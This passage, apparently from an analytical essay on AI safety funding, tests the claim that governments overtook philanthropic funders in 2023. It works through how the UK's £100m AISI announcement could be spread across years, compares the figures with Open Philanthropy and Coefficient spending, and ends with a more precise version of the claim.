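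The date is the weakest part of the claim that governments overtook philanthropy in 2023, because it could depend on how an analyst spreads one announcement across years. The £100m for the taskforce that became AISI comes to $134m. If all of it is counted in 2023, it is almost three times the $46m that McAleese found from Open Philanthropy. Spread over three years, it would be about $45m a year, which is level with Open Philanthropy alone and less than all philanthropic funders together.

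Other sources don't make that announcement easier to interpret. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a guide by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, lists AISI's funding as £100m, secure until 2030. Dividing that sum by the seven years from 2024 to 2030 gives about £14m a year, less than a quarter of what AISI actually plans to spend.

By 2025 the claim no longer holds under the wide rule, since Coefficient alone spent nearly three times as much as the two institutes. It may be right for technical research. Readers could check a version that gave the year, scope and amounts, such as "In 2025, governments and philanthropic funders each spent roughly $140m on technical AI safety, and philanthropic funders spent about three times as much as governments on the whole field."
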